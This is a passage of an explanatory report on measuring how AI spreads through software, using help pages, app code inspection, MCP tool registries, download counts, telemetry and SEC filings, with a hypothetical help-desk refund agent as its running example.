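# Measuring AI diffusion through software documentation and product telemetry

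## What counts as AI spreading into software, and what traces does it leave?

AI diffusion is the spread of an AI capability from its first release to its use across products, firms and people. Most of it happens through software, such as a chat window, a button in an email program, or a system an employer already pays for. Companies create records as they build, sell and run software, including help pages, source code, server logs and job advertisements for engineers. Researchers use these records to estimate how far AI has spread, but companies make them for other reasons. A vendor writes a help page to reduce support calls and keeps a server log to find bugs and bill customers. Much of the work of measurement is therefore deciding what each record can show about the spread of AI.

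Everett Rogers popularised the theory of diffusion in a 1962 book, treating diffusion as a process in which an innovation reaches the members of a social system over time. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, applies the idea to AI in four steps: methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. Large language models are a method, and an AI code editor is a product. Individuals who make simple apps with it are early adopters, and adaptation follows as people change what they do. Narayanan stresses the gap between methods and products, because testing a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful.

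### From a working model to an unattended refund

For software, it helps to divide the customer's end of diffusion more finely. The full sequence then has five stages: a model can do a task, a vendor ships that capability in a product, a customer turns it on, people use it repeatedly, and someone allows it to act without approval.

A hypothetical vendor sells help-desk software to 1,000 business customers. An AI model becomes good enough to read a complaint, look up the order and decide on a refund, but the vendor's customers don't have access to it yet. The vendor then builds an AI agent on the model, a program that can take those steps itself, and describes it in the help pages as a feature of every account. Three hundred customers switch it on. At 120 of those, staff use it every week, mostly to draft replies. Fifteen of the 120 let it issue refunds without anyone checking first.

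| What has happened | Customers | "Adoption" |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor documents the agent for every account | 1,000 | 100% |
| The customer switches it on | 300 | 30% |
| Staff use it every week | 120 | 12% |
| It issues refunds unattended | 15 | 1.5% |

This vendor could report any of the four figures as the share of customers that have adopted the agent, and each would be accurate for a different measure. It helps to distinguish availability (whether customers can use a feature), adoption (whether they use it at all), and intensity (how much they use it). Switching on an agent falls between availability and adoption, because an administrator can enable one that no one in the company ever opens.

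Different people decide whether an AI tool is available, whether it is used, and whether it can act without review. A product manager can make it available to every user in one afternoon with a software update. Weekly use depends on whether several hundred support clerks find the tool worth their time, and letting it issue refunds unattended depends on a manager who is accountable for the mistaken ones. A fast rise at one stage is therefore weak evidence of a fast rise at the next.

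Counting "repeated use" requires a definition. According to Young's *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), Microsoft's dashboard for its Copilot assistant counts anyone who took one intentional action in the past 28 days as active. A stricter Microsoft category, the habitual user, requires use in at least nine of the past twelve weeks. Young proposes also measuring whether the work itself has changed. Under that scheme, a person has integrated the tool after at least six active weeks, provided that at least 60% of sessions involve multi-step work and at least 55% of tasks succeed. Young acknowledges that these cut-offs are proposals that nobody has yet checked against real outcomes. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) similarly distinguishes firms that use AI in at least one business function from those that embed it in recurring processes.

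The last stage differs in kind from the others because it depends on autonomy, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice separate from the agent's capability. Its five levels are named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy. An agent that can only call a calculator has very little reach, but its autonomy is high if it runs all day in the background with no one watching. In the help-desk example, all 120 firms can have the same model and tools, with only a setting separating the 15 from the rest.

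That setting can also make the count at the previous stage misleading, because staff have less reason to open an agent that runs on a schedule or a trigger. Young points out that human-started sessions can then fall in the same way at an organisation that has successfully delegated work and at one that has given up on the tool.

### What happens when the agent issues a refund

Suppose a shopper writes in about a broken kettle. The help-desk software sends the message to a model on an AI company's servers through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another. The model cannot move money itself, but it can produce a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and supplies the details the tool needs. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result. The model might call one tool to find the order, another to check the return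 window, and a third to pay the refund.

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) sorts tools the same way. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model. In the kettle case, the refund tool is the only action tool and the only one that can cost the shop money.

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024. An MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools to agents in the standard's format, and it can run on a laptop. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How are AI Agents used?*, compares the standard to a universal plug because a developer wraps a calendar or a cryptocurrency wallet once, and any compatible agent can then use it. A sample tool call that the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) published with the July version of the standard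 contains the method "tools/call", the tool name "search" and a single argument, the query "otters".

The July version also lets a tool pause mid-call and request confirmation from the user. The application's developers decide whether anyone is asked. The official Model Context Protocol documentation recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but the standard does not require any particular way of involving users. So a published refund tool is evidence that an agent could pay refunds, but it doesn't indicate who approves them.

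There is no agreed test for when a program with tools becomes an "AI agent". Here, the term broadly means an AI model with tools that let it take actions, often over many steps. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) call existing definitions nebulous and set four working criteria: autonomy, goal complexity, interaction with an environment, and generality. In practice, they require, among other things, that a system reliably make at least three tool calls on its own and have write access to a computer. A help-desk bot that only suggests replies would not qualify, though its vendor may well sell it as an agent.

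Meanwhile, the help-desk software sends its maker telemetry, which consists of automatically transmitted records of how people use the software. One row might hold a time, an account number and the event "refund issued". The row also shows that a clerk approved the refund only if an engineer thought to log approvals.

Researchers often classify the work in such records using O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks, which the department updates through surveys of workers. The O\*NET Resource Center's *O\*NET® 30.3 Database* contains 18,796 task statements and 1,016 occupation entries. A researcher, or more often a language model processing millions of records, matches each record to the closest task. The kettle refund would probably match a task listed for customer service representatives. The match describes the work, but the person doing it may have a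 different occupation.

Matches like these are used to estimate occupational exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or is seen doing. Risk exposure instead measures how much agent activity takes place where a failure or misuse could cause harm. A translator's job may have high occupational exposure even if the agents involved can do very little damage.

### AI inside software and AI that writes software

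The help-desk agent is AI built into a product, and the product calls a model each time the agent handles a complaint. Programmers can also use AI to write a product's code, and the finished product may contain no AI. For example, a coding agent can write an entire payroll program that never calls a model. A team can also write an app by hand even if its main feature is a chatbot.

Using AI to write software and building AI into a product leave different evidence, sometimes in the same folder. A file named CLAUDE.md holds instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and suggests that the developers worked with it. A line that connects the running program to Anthropic's API shows that the product itself uses a model. A count of every match for "Claude" in the code would combine the two. They are easy to confuse in MCP servers, which all exist to serve AI agents and some of which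 were written with AI's help. Stein records whether AI helped write a tool separately from what the tool does, to gauge how far agents could widen their own range of actions by building tools.

### Six kinds of trace

No single record covers all the stages. Public traces mostly show what vendors and developers have made available, while traces of use tend to be stored on company servers.

| Trace | What it records | Stage it observes |
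|---|---|---|
| Product documents | Features a vendor describes to customers | Availability |
| Published agent tools | What developers have equipped agents to do; with download counts, how often people install the tools | Availability, with a hint of adoption |
| Code | Connections to AI models inside a product; signs that AI helped write it | Availability of AI in the product; adoption of AI by its developers |
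| API traffic | Calls from programs to models, and their size | Adoption and intensity |
| Usage logs | What users and agents do, session by session | Adoption and intensity; unattended action, if the log includes approvals |
| Job postings | Skills and roles for which employers are hiring | A firm's plans to build or use AI |

The first stage, a model being able to do something, is missing from the table because developers establish it by testing models.

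Several of these traces are easy to over-interpret. A product document can leave out a feature, so Staufer and colleagues write "none found" where they saw no public information and reserve "none" for confirmed absence. Download counts track installations rather than use. Stein notes that a developer who sets up a coding agent on a fresh virtual machine can add to the count without the agent ever calling the tool, while a company that installs from its own private copy adds nothing. API traffic shows the operator which business account sent a request, but usually doesn't identify the end user, such as a clerk or shopper. A job posting shows what an employer wants, but the job may never be filled.

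### Units, denominators and errors

A rate of AI use means little unless its author states what they counted, out of what total, and over what period. The fifteen help-desk customers with unattended refunds are 1.5% of all customers, 5% of those that switched the agent on, and 12.5% of the weekly users. Counting refunds instead of customers can change the figure much more. If those fifteen are large retailers that process 40% of all refunds on the platform, the agent may be issuing up to 40% of refunds unattended. The period also matters, because more customers will have used the agent at least once this quarter than the 120 who use it every week.

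In *Measuring AI Diffusion*, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) state their measure in full. Their unit is a person, their denominator is a country's population aged 15 to 64, and their period is a month, leaving out anyone with under 90 minutes of recorded usage in that month. Denominators are harder to get than they look because an event log contains only people who did something, so the clerks who never opened the agent don't appear in it. Young's remedy is to join the log to a roster of everyone who has access.

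Even a well-specified rate can be wrong. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) adapts the error categories of survey research to digital traces. It distinguishes error, which is any gap between the measured value and the true one, from bias, which is error consistently in one direction. More data reduces random error but does not reduce bias.

Coverage bias arises when a data source leaves out part of the population it is meant to describe. Suppose the vendor's log records only the web version of the help desk, and 30 of the 120 weekly customers use only the phone app. The vendor will count 90 customers and report 9% instead of 12%.

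Selection bias arises when the observed cases differ systematically from the rest. Suppose 400 of 1,000 customers agree to share telemetry, and they tend to be keener on the agent than the others. Of these 400, 72 use it weekly, compared with 48 of the other 600. The shared data give a weekly usage rate of 18%, but the rate among all 1,000 customers is 12%. Another year of data from the same 400 would not correct this bias.

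Measurement error is a mismatch between what the record captures and what the researcher wants to know. Sen and colleagues give the example of someone who collects web searches about the US president by looking for "Trump" and also gets searches about playing a trump card. Searching help pages for "agent" has the same problem, since help-desk companies have long used that word for the people who answer the phone.

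## What do product documents and app code show about AI built into software?

Vendors usually announce an AI feature in a release note and explain it on a help page before many customers have tried it, so product documents are among the earliest public signs that a capability has reached a product. Researchers use document mining to measure the availability of these features, systematically collecting the pages and classifying what each one describes. An app's code offers a partial check on this measure, because AI that runs inside an app usually leaves recognisable files or function names there.

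### How document mining works

To measure what share of software contains AI, a researcher first chooses a panel of products without looking at their AI features. The panel might be the 200 best-selling business applications of January 2024. If the researcher instead searched the web for "AI software", every product on the list would have AI, and the measured share would be 100% in every year. The AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, covers only agents. They used AI models to find 95 candidates and kept 30, each of which had to show some sign of importance, such as 10,000 searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Because it includes only agents, the index can show what developers disclose about prominent agents but not what share of software contains one.

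Next, the researcher collects dated documents for every product. Release notes carry dates, but vendors overwrite help pages, so older versions have to come from an archive. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) studied how AI companies disclose changes to their models. Where a current page had changed or had too little information, they used Internet Archive copies from one, three, six and twelve months earlier. They also saved the web address, access date and exact wording behind each score so that others could check it. Archived copies give only a range of dates for when a feature was documented. If the March copy of a help page lacks the refund agent and the June copy has it, the vendor documented it between those two copies.

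A keyword search picks out passages that may concern AI, and a person or a language model reads each one in context. For example, a release note for help-desk software might read, "Admins can now let the assistant issue refunds up to $50 without review." A useful record of this note has separate fields for the capability (issuing refunds), its status (available now), who can enable it (an administrator) and the approval rule (no review needed up to $50). The note doesn't indicate whether the setting is on by default, so the researcher has to check the help page.

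Permissions are harder to record than capabilities because one product can have several settings. Staufer and colleagues describe Breeze, a set of business agents from the software company HubSpot. The agents' actions need approval by default, but customers can change this during set-up, and agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. Neither "yes" nor "no" would be accurate in a field for "requires approval". The index rates the most capable version a customer could readily configure, so its autonomy ratings describe what a product allows, which may be well beyond how most customers run it.

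The researcher also has to remove duplicates. A vendor may describe the refund feature in a release note, a help page and three blog posts, and the researcher should merge these into one record with the earliest date. Otherwise a vendor that posts often will appear to have more AI than one that rarely posts.

Finally, people check a sample of the records. Staufer and colleagues had a second annotator review all 1,350 entries in the index, who found 37 discrepancies. They then used GPT-5.2 to look for more errors and gave the companies four weeks to send corrections, though only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Despite these checks, the published totals differ. The University of Cambridge's February 2026 news release, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, reports 198 entries with no information and five agents with known security incidents, while the paper reports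 227 and eight. Both describe the same 30 agents at the end of 2025, so the difference comes from the coding. A researcher comparing two years of such data could easily mistake a difference of that size for a trend.

### What the documents of 30 agents leave out

The index has 45 fields for each agent, covering the product, the company behind it, its technical capabilities, its autonomy and user controls, its interactions with websites and other software, and its safety. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 17% of all entries. For the eight safety fields, which include guardrails, outside testing and known incidents, they found none for 135 of 240 entries, or 56%.

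| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 66% |
| Browser agents | 5 | 60% |
| Chat agents | 12 | 44% |

Developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and there was no information on third-party testing for 23 agents. Only four agents had their own safety document, rather than one about the underlying model. The omissions are largest for business workflow agents, which, once a customer has set them up, are often triggered by events such as a new email and run without human involvement. Four agents that act autonomously had no documented way to be stopped.

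Some of these developers may have run safety tests and kept the results private. For measuring diffusion, documents are a much better source on what an agent can do than on the conditions under which it operates.

### What code inspection adds

Marketing text can describe AI that isn't in the product, or be too vague to show what kind of AI it is. *LLMAID* (Liu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that looks for AI in the code of Android apps. The tool unpacks an app's installation file and extracts the names of code packages, function calls, model files and web addresses. After discarding standard parts of Java and Android, it uses a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to explain what each remaining component does and then decide whether the component counts as AI. For example, a package called "com.google.mlkit.vision.objects" detects objects in images. The tool classifies any app with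 at least one AI component as an AI app.

When Liu and colleagues had the model decide before explaining rather than after, the average time per app fell by 65%, but the tool found 2,192 AI components instead of 2,859.

To test accuracy, two of the researchers hand-labelled 49,371 components from 382 apps that an older tool had identified as using AI. Of the components LLMAID flagged, 98% were AI (its precision), and it flagged 93% of all the AI components (its recall). On a newer set of 3,819 apps released from 2019 to 2023, precision was 97% and recall 91%.

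Liu and colleagues chose these newer apps because their descriptions on Google Play strongly suggested AI. LLMAID found AI components in only 1,366 of them, or 36%. The older tool, which relies on fixed rules, found them in 555. (The paper describes this as "242% more", but 1,366 is 146% more than 555.) Just over half of the AI components were for computer vision, such as detecting objects or recognising faces.

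The tool can miss AI in an app, so the other 64% of apps were not necessarily falsely advertised. Some apps download their AI parts only when a user needs them, so those parts are missing from the file that the tool unpacks. Developers also disguise their code by replacing meaningful names with strings like "d.f.e.x.b", which a language model cannot interpret.

AI called over a network is harder still to detect. A photo app that recognises faces on the phone has to carry a model file, which an inspector can find. A writing app that sends text straight to OpenAI contains OpenAI's web address. But many vendors have the app contact their own server, which then calls the model, partly because this keeps the vendor's API key out of a file that anyone can unpack. Such an app contains only the vendor's address, which may also handle logins and payments. Web requests made up 120 of the 11,081 AI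 components that Liu and colleagues found in the newer apps. The 91% recall doesn't capture this loss, because they calculated it from components present in the app, and AI on a vendor's server may leave none.

Access to the vendor's code would help only partly. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that standard dependency tools, which list the outside code a program needs, do not track how a product's prompts depend on a particular model's behaviour. The company that runs the model can also replace it without the vendor changing any code.

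When AI leaves a trace in an app's code, the code can be far more specific than the marketing. The store description of the writing app Copy.ai advertises well-structured emails written with "advanced techniques". LLMAID identified OpenAI's API in the app's code, with functions for chat, editing text and adapting a model. Code can also reveal AI that a vendor never mentions, but the sample of 3,819 apps can't show how common this is, since every app in it advertised AI. Code inspection can also overcount AI use, because an app may contain an AI library that it never runs.

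### Changelogs record launches better than changes

A feature can become much more capable while its help page stays the same. Whether outsiders can tell depends partly on the company that supplies the model. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine such companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on what they disclose after releasing a model. Eight keep a public changelog.

Far fewer, three or four of the nine companies, use it to record changes in how an existing model behaves. The paper's text says four, but the score in brackets beside it is 3/9. The scores for each company are in a separate spreadsheet, so the paper alone doesn't show which number is right. Two of the nine flag changes relevant to safety, such as a model refusing more requests.

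A model's name can stay the same while the model behind it changes. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, offered "deepseek-chat" through its API for nineteen months and used that name for ten documented releases in turn. A software vendor using the name would have received a different model after each change, but might not have updated its own help page. DeepSeek published these changes, but none of the seven companies with both an API and a chatbot disclosed which dated version of a model the chatbot was running.

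One rater assigned these scores, and a co-author checked the evidence afterwards. The scores cover only what an outsider can see, but they still give a reason to treat release notes as a record of launches. A count of new AI features per year will miss improvements to existing features, and those improvements may matter more to users.

### Correcting for classifier error

When a model sorts thousands of passages, it makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity (another word for recall) is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. If people label a sample by hand, the researcher can estimate both and correct the total:

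true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 12% of 10,000 help pages as describing an AI agent. The true share is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.07 / 0.80, or 8.75%. Of the 875 pages that do describe an agent, the classifier flags about 744. It also wrongly flags about 456 of the other 9,125 pages (5%), so 38% of the 1,200 flagged pages are mistakes.

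When the feature is rare, the estimated share depends heavily on specificity. If the researcher estimated the specificity of 0.95 from only 200 hand-labelled pages, the real value could plausibly be between 0.92 and 0.98. The true share could then be between about 5% and 12%, even if the sensitivity were known exactly.

Correcting for classification errors can also raise an estimate. Karasan (2026), in *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, studied reports that large US companies filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, from 2017 to 2025. A small language model classified 26,279 passages about AI and flagged 11.6% as stating that the company currently uses AI for a particular purpose. An audit of 1,000 passages put the model's sensitivity at only 56.6% and its specificity at 97.3%. With these figures, the formula gives a corrected share of 16.5%, which matches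 Karasan's own estimate, taken directly from the weighted audit.

The share of AI passages that reported current use roughly halved between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025, from 18.4% to 9.3% before correction and from 25.8% to 13.5% after it. The uncorrected figures were too low in both periods but showed a similar relative decline. Uncorrected trends won't always be this close, because a classifier's error rates can change as companies change how they write.

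### New words for old features

Suppose that the same 60 of the 200 products in the panel suggested replies to emails in both 2022 and 2025. In 2022, 15 of the vendors called this "AI" and the rest called it "smart replies" or "predictive text". By 2025, 50 called it "AI". A keyword search for "AI" would show AI features spreading from 7.5% of products to 25%, although the same products offered the feature in both years.

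The error correction fixes this only if the researcher labels a separate sample for each year. The search found 15 of the 60 products in 2022, a sensitivity of 25%, and 50 of the 60 in 2025, a sensitivity of 83%. Dividing each year's result by that year's sensitivity gives the correct 30% both times. Applying the 2025 sensitivity to both years would leave most of the false growth. A more direct remedy is to define the feature by what it does, then search older pages for its earlier names.

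Karasan tested for part of this problem by removing newer terms such as "generative AI" and "large language model" from the search. The number of AI passages per 100 filings still rose about sixfold, from 29 to 176. With the newer terms included, it reached 185. New vocabulary therefore explains little of the growth in that study. As Karasan notes, though, the test can't detect companies that used to describe similar technology in words that were never among the search terms.

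### Exaggerated claims and company filings

Some vendors also overstate what their products do, a practice known as AI washing. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) compares it to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate their environmental record, because outsiders find both kinds of claim hard to verify. According to *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026), companies can keep their annual reports legally cautious while making bolder claims in promotional videos and on social media.

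US law prohibits materially false or misleading statements in company filings, which is one reason to look at them. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that the share of US annual reports mentioning AI rose from 19% in 2022 to 51% in 2024. But many of these mentions are warnings about competitors, regulation or other risks, rather than descriptions of the company's own use of AI.

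Karasan counted passages about AI in filings and, separately, those reporting current use. Between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025, passages about AI became 6.3 times as common per filing, while those reporting current use became 3.3 times as common. About 89% of the added text reported no current use. In 2023, AI passages rose from 44 to 71 per 100 filings, but those reporting use stayed at about nine until 2024, when they jumped to 25. Counting all mentions would therefore date the surge in reported use a year too early. Several passages can describe the same system, so the number of passages reporting use is not a count of companies or deployments.

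Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, extracted the paragraphs containing AI keywords from companies' annual reports and had GPT-5-mini rate each company's AI adoption from 1 to 5. In 2025, 11% of the companies in this index of large US firms scored 5, meaning AI was a core part of their strategy and operations. Another 10% scored 4, meaning they had AI in production and explicitly expected financial results from it. In 2022, the two groups together made up 5%.

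The scale mixes how much a company uses AI with how it writes about money. Fiserv, a payments company, scored 3 for stating that it currently uses AI for customer service and to reduce fraud. FedEx scored 4 for a passage about AI creating opportunities for efficiency and about robots it was still testing. A company could therefore move up a level by starting to discuss savings from a system it already had. More than half of energy companies scored 1, but that score includes companies that mention AI only as a risk, so it is weak evidence of whether they use AI.

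The method's average scores by industry correlate fairly well with outside data. Yu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.76 with a US Census Bureau survey of businesses, and of 0.87 in 2025 with payments for AI products recorded by Ramp, a corporate card company. This is good evidence that the scores rank industries sensibly, but it doesn't show that 21% is the right level, because doubling every score would give the same correlations.

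### Undocumented features, vanished pages and unused features

Vendors have little reason to write help pages for AI that customers never operate, such as spam filters or fraud checks, so document mining will miss much of it. It will find more of the features that customers have to switch on, because those need instructions, and more of the features that help sell the product.

Vendors also often delete documentation when they discontinue a product, so someone who reconstructs 2022 from pages that still exist will see only the products that survived. This survivorship bias can create a false trend. Liu and colleagues searched an archive with 23.3 million entries but kept only the roughly 2.3 million apps that were still on Google Play. Their count for 2019 therefore omits an AI app that launched that year and was withdrawn in 2021. Older apps have had more time to be withdrawn, which could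 explain part of the rise they show in AI apps by year of release. A fixed panel avoids the problem if the researcher keeps discontinued products in it and records a page with no archived copy as missing, instead of as a product without AI.

Lastly, a documented feature may have no users. The help-desk vendor's pages would read the same if no customer had ever switched the agent on. Documents can give a slightly better idea of use if the researcher also records whether the feature is on by default, which price plans include it and whether the vendor is still rolling it out. An agent that is off by default and comes only with the most expensive plan is available to far fewer people than a simple count of products suggests.

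## What do published agent tools show about what agents are equipped to do?

The description of an MCP server has to be more specific than a vendor's help page about an agent, because agents read the names and descriptions of the server's tools to decide which one to call. Thousands of developers publish their servers, so researchers can read the same lists and count how many tools search a database, edit a file or send money. These counts show what developers have equipped agents to do. Researchers often add download figures to estimate what agents actually do, but those figures are much weaker evidence.

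### How Stein collected and labelled the tools

Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published the study in March 2026. Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star (roughly a user's bookmark). Adding servers from Smithery, a public directory, brought the total to 73,338 candidates. After removing duplicates, Stein used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to discard documentation and unrelated code, and kept only servers whose descriptions clearly named their tools. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, or about nine tools each.

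Stein read each server's description only once, in October 2025 for older servers and in February 2026 for newer ones. If a developer launched a server with a search tool in December 2024 and added a delete tool the following August, both tools appear in the data from December 2024. The trends therefore reflect new servers and changes in which servers people download, but not when existing servers gained tools.

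The same model gave each tool three labels. The first label classifies the tool as perception, reasoning or action. For example, "get_database_records" is a perception tool, "calculate_statistics" is a reasoning tool and "execute_trade" is an action tool. The second label is generality. A general-purpose server gives agents access to a broad environment, such as the web or a whole computer, while a narrow-purpose one connects them to something specific, such as a single company's payment system. Stein applied this label to whole servers, so all the tools on a server share it.

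The third label is the closest O\*NET task. The full task list would not fit in one prompt, so the model first chose one of 12 broad areas of work, then one of about 33 clusters within that area, and then one of about 47 tasks in that cluster. Stein mostly reports the 12 broad areas because the finer matches are unreliable. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on fewer than 70% of them.

Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning labelled samples of the data without seeing the model's answers.

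| Label | Human agreement with the model | Kappa among the humans |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, reasoning or action (tools) | 81% | 0.7 |
| Perception, reasoning or action (servers) | 78% | 0.5 |
| Area of work (tools) | 74% | 0.57 |
| Area of work (servers) | 78% | 0.32 |
| General or narrow purpose (servers) | 72% | 0.3 |

Fleiss' kappa measures how much people agree beyond what chance would produce, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

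kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people label servers at random, each calling 80% of them software. They will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agree 78% of the time, kappa is (0.78 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.31. A high rate of agreement can therefore come with a weak kappa when most servers belong to one category, as they do here.

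Of the three labels, action is the most reliable and generality is the least, because people with relevant training often disagreed about which servers were general-purpose.

### Half the tools only read, but people mostly download tools that act

| | Share of published tools | Share of downloads, November 2024 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Perception tools | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning tools | 13.4% | 3.3% |
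| Action tools | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| Tools on general-purpose servers | 14.3% | 45.4% |

Over those 16 months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of monthly downloads. Tools for controlling browsers and computers accounted for much of the rise. One example is Microsoft's Playwright server, which lets an agent click through web pages.

General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads but stayed at about 21% of published servers, so the rise reflects a change in what people installed rather than in the mix developers published. I put less weight on this nine-point rise than on the 38-point rise in action tools, because it is smaller and depends on the weakest label.

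Software and IT account for 67% of published tools and 90% of server downloads. Business, finance and customer service come second, with 18% of tools and 5% of server downloads. To gauge the stakes of action tools, Stein used an O\*NET survey in which workers rate how much their decisions affect other people, money or their employer's reputation. Most action tools belong to occupations in the middle of that scale, such as systems administration. Finance is a high-stakes exception, partly because of tools that make payments. In other high-stakes occupations, the tools tend to do the less consequential parts of the job. For instance, medical tools process images but don't authorise prescriptions.

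The institute's blog post about Stein's paper says action tools started at 24% of downloads, while the paper says 27%. The post also puts business and finance at 14% of tools, while the paper puts it at 18% of tools and gives 14% as a share of servers. The paper gives two figures for the US share of downloads, about 50% in its results and 57% in its conclusion. More importantly, its abstract describes the action share as a share of "total usage", but the data only cover downloads.

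### What a download can and can't show

The download figures come from npm and the Python Package Index, two public sites from which programmers install code. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to them, or about 20%. The figures don't show whether the other servers are popular or unused.

Even for the matched servers, downloads count installs rather than calls, so Stein cautions that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out, not what companies run routinely.

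Downloads are also highly concentrated, with 13 servers accounting for 79% of them on npm and 13 for 43% on the Python Package Index. Mislabelling one very popular server could therefore noticeably change the results. Somewhat reassuringly, the action share also rose among servers published by registered companies, from 21% to 71%. These servers hold only 5% of the tools but received 45 million of the 78 million downloads.

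Smithery's data provide a partial check on package downloads because they count uses of servers through its platform, including servers that users never install. Software accounts for 80% of those uses according to the paper's text, and 65% or 75% in an appendix table. All three figures are below 90%, which suggests that package downloads overstate software's share of agents' tool use.

### One install counts as a use of every tool

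People install whole servers, so the sites have no download figures for individual tools. Stein fills the gap by counting each install as one use of every tool on the server. This gives servers with many tools more weight, as a hypothetical pair of servers shows:

| Server | Installs | Tools | Action tools | Assumed uses | Assumed action uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 15 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
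| B | 100 | 2 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Both | 200 | 22 | 15 | 2,200 | 1,500 |

Action tools account for 1,500 of the 2,200 assumed uses, or 68%. Averaging the two servers' shares instead gives 37.5%, because action tools are 75% of the tools on server A and none of those on server B. Both calculations use the same installs, and neither measures what the agents did. If everyone who installed server A used it only to search, the true action share would be zero.

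The result also depends on how developers divide up their tools. Suppose server A's developer merges the 15 action tools into one that takes the action's name as an input. Agents can do the same things as before, but action tools now make up 100 of 800 assumed uses, or 12.5%.

Software's share of downloads is 90% by server and 94% by tool, so the choice of weighting matters little for software. It could matter more for the action share, because a browser server may have separate tools for clicking, typing and scrolling. If such a server becomes popular, each install adds several action "uses".

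### How many tools can do a whole task?

*Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, introduces a larger dataset, the Agentic Task Ecosystem. In May 2026 Cohere collected 696,291 tools from 123,069 server listings in seven public directories. It found the closest O\*NET task for each tool, then asked a language model whether the tool carries out that task. Tools failed if they only informed a person, or if they handled one step of a process that a person still coordinated. About 18,000 tools (2.6%) passed.

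These tools match 1,380 task statements, about 15% of the O\*NET tasks that software could perform. More than a thousand of the tools match a single graphic design task, "Use computer software to generate new images." Of 923 occupations, 419 have no matching tools. Agents may still be useful in some of those occupations, because the method assigns each tool only to its closest task. A general browser tool could help people in hundreds of jobs but would count towards only one task.

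Cohere also compared its data with the theoretical exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues, who rated whether a language model with supporting software could at least halve the time a task takes. Occupations with higher exposure scores tended to have greater tool coverage, with a correlation of 0.54 across 178 occupations. If this is an ordinary linear correlation, the scores account for only about 29% of the variation in coverage (0.54²). The comparison includes only occupations with enough matched tools to measure, so it excludes the 419 with none.

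The scores did not predict whether tools handle the routine or the specialised parts of a job. For 65 occupations, Cohere could also compare the tools with surveys of workers and experts. The tools developers had built were in line with experts' views of what AI could do, but had no relationship to what workers wanted automated.

Cohere calls the 2.6% a floor because its data omit companies' private tools, which may do more of the back-office work that O\*NET describes. But private tools would add to both the total and the number that pass, so including them could raise or lower the percentage. The language model's mistakes could also change it substantially. If the model wrongly passed 1% of the tools that should have failed, almost 7,000 of the 18,000 passing tools would be errors, and the true share would be about 1.6%. Cohere's post gives no error rate for this test.

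### Why 67% and 2.6% are compatible

Stein labelled every tool by the kind of work it most resembles and whether it can change anything. Cohere tested whether a tool can complete a recorded task by itself. Stein would label the refund tool from the help-desk example as an action tool for business and customer service. The tool would probably fail Cohere's test, because someone or something else still has to read the complaint and decide whether to issue the refund.

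Agents combine tools, and a dozen tools that each fail the test could together handle a complaint from start to finish. The 2.6% figure is therefore not the share of work that agents can automate. Cohere sorted the unmatched tools into 1,136 categories of work. Of these, 693 were parts of recognised tasks, and only 35, such as choosing synthetic voices or judging whether an agent is trustworthy, had no plausible counterpart in O\*NET.

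The two studies agree that computing accounts for most tools, though in Cohere's case this covers only the tools matched to an occupation. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) appears to contradict both. It extracted tools from the source code of servers on 17 marketplaces, classed only 15% as software development, and concluded that MCP has outgrown software development. However, its 18 categories include separate ones for infrastructure (another 11%), AI, data and the web, much of which Stein would count as IT. The marketplaces also differ, and several are Chinese, but the categories alone could explain much of the gap.

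### Counting tools is harder than it sounds

Estimates of the number of servers and tools vary widely depending on where researchers look and what evidence they require. *A Large-Scale Dataset of MCP Implementations on GitHub* (2026) required evidence in the code itself and counted far fewer servers than other studies.

| Study | Where the servers came from | Servers | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Large-Scale Dataset of MCP Implementations on GitHub* | GitHub projects, confirmed from their code | 2,297 | Not counted here |
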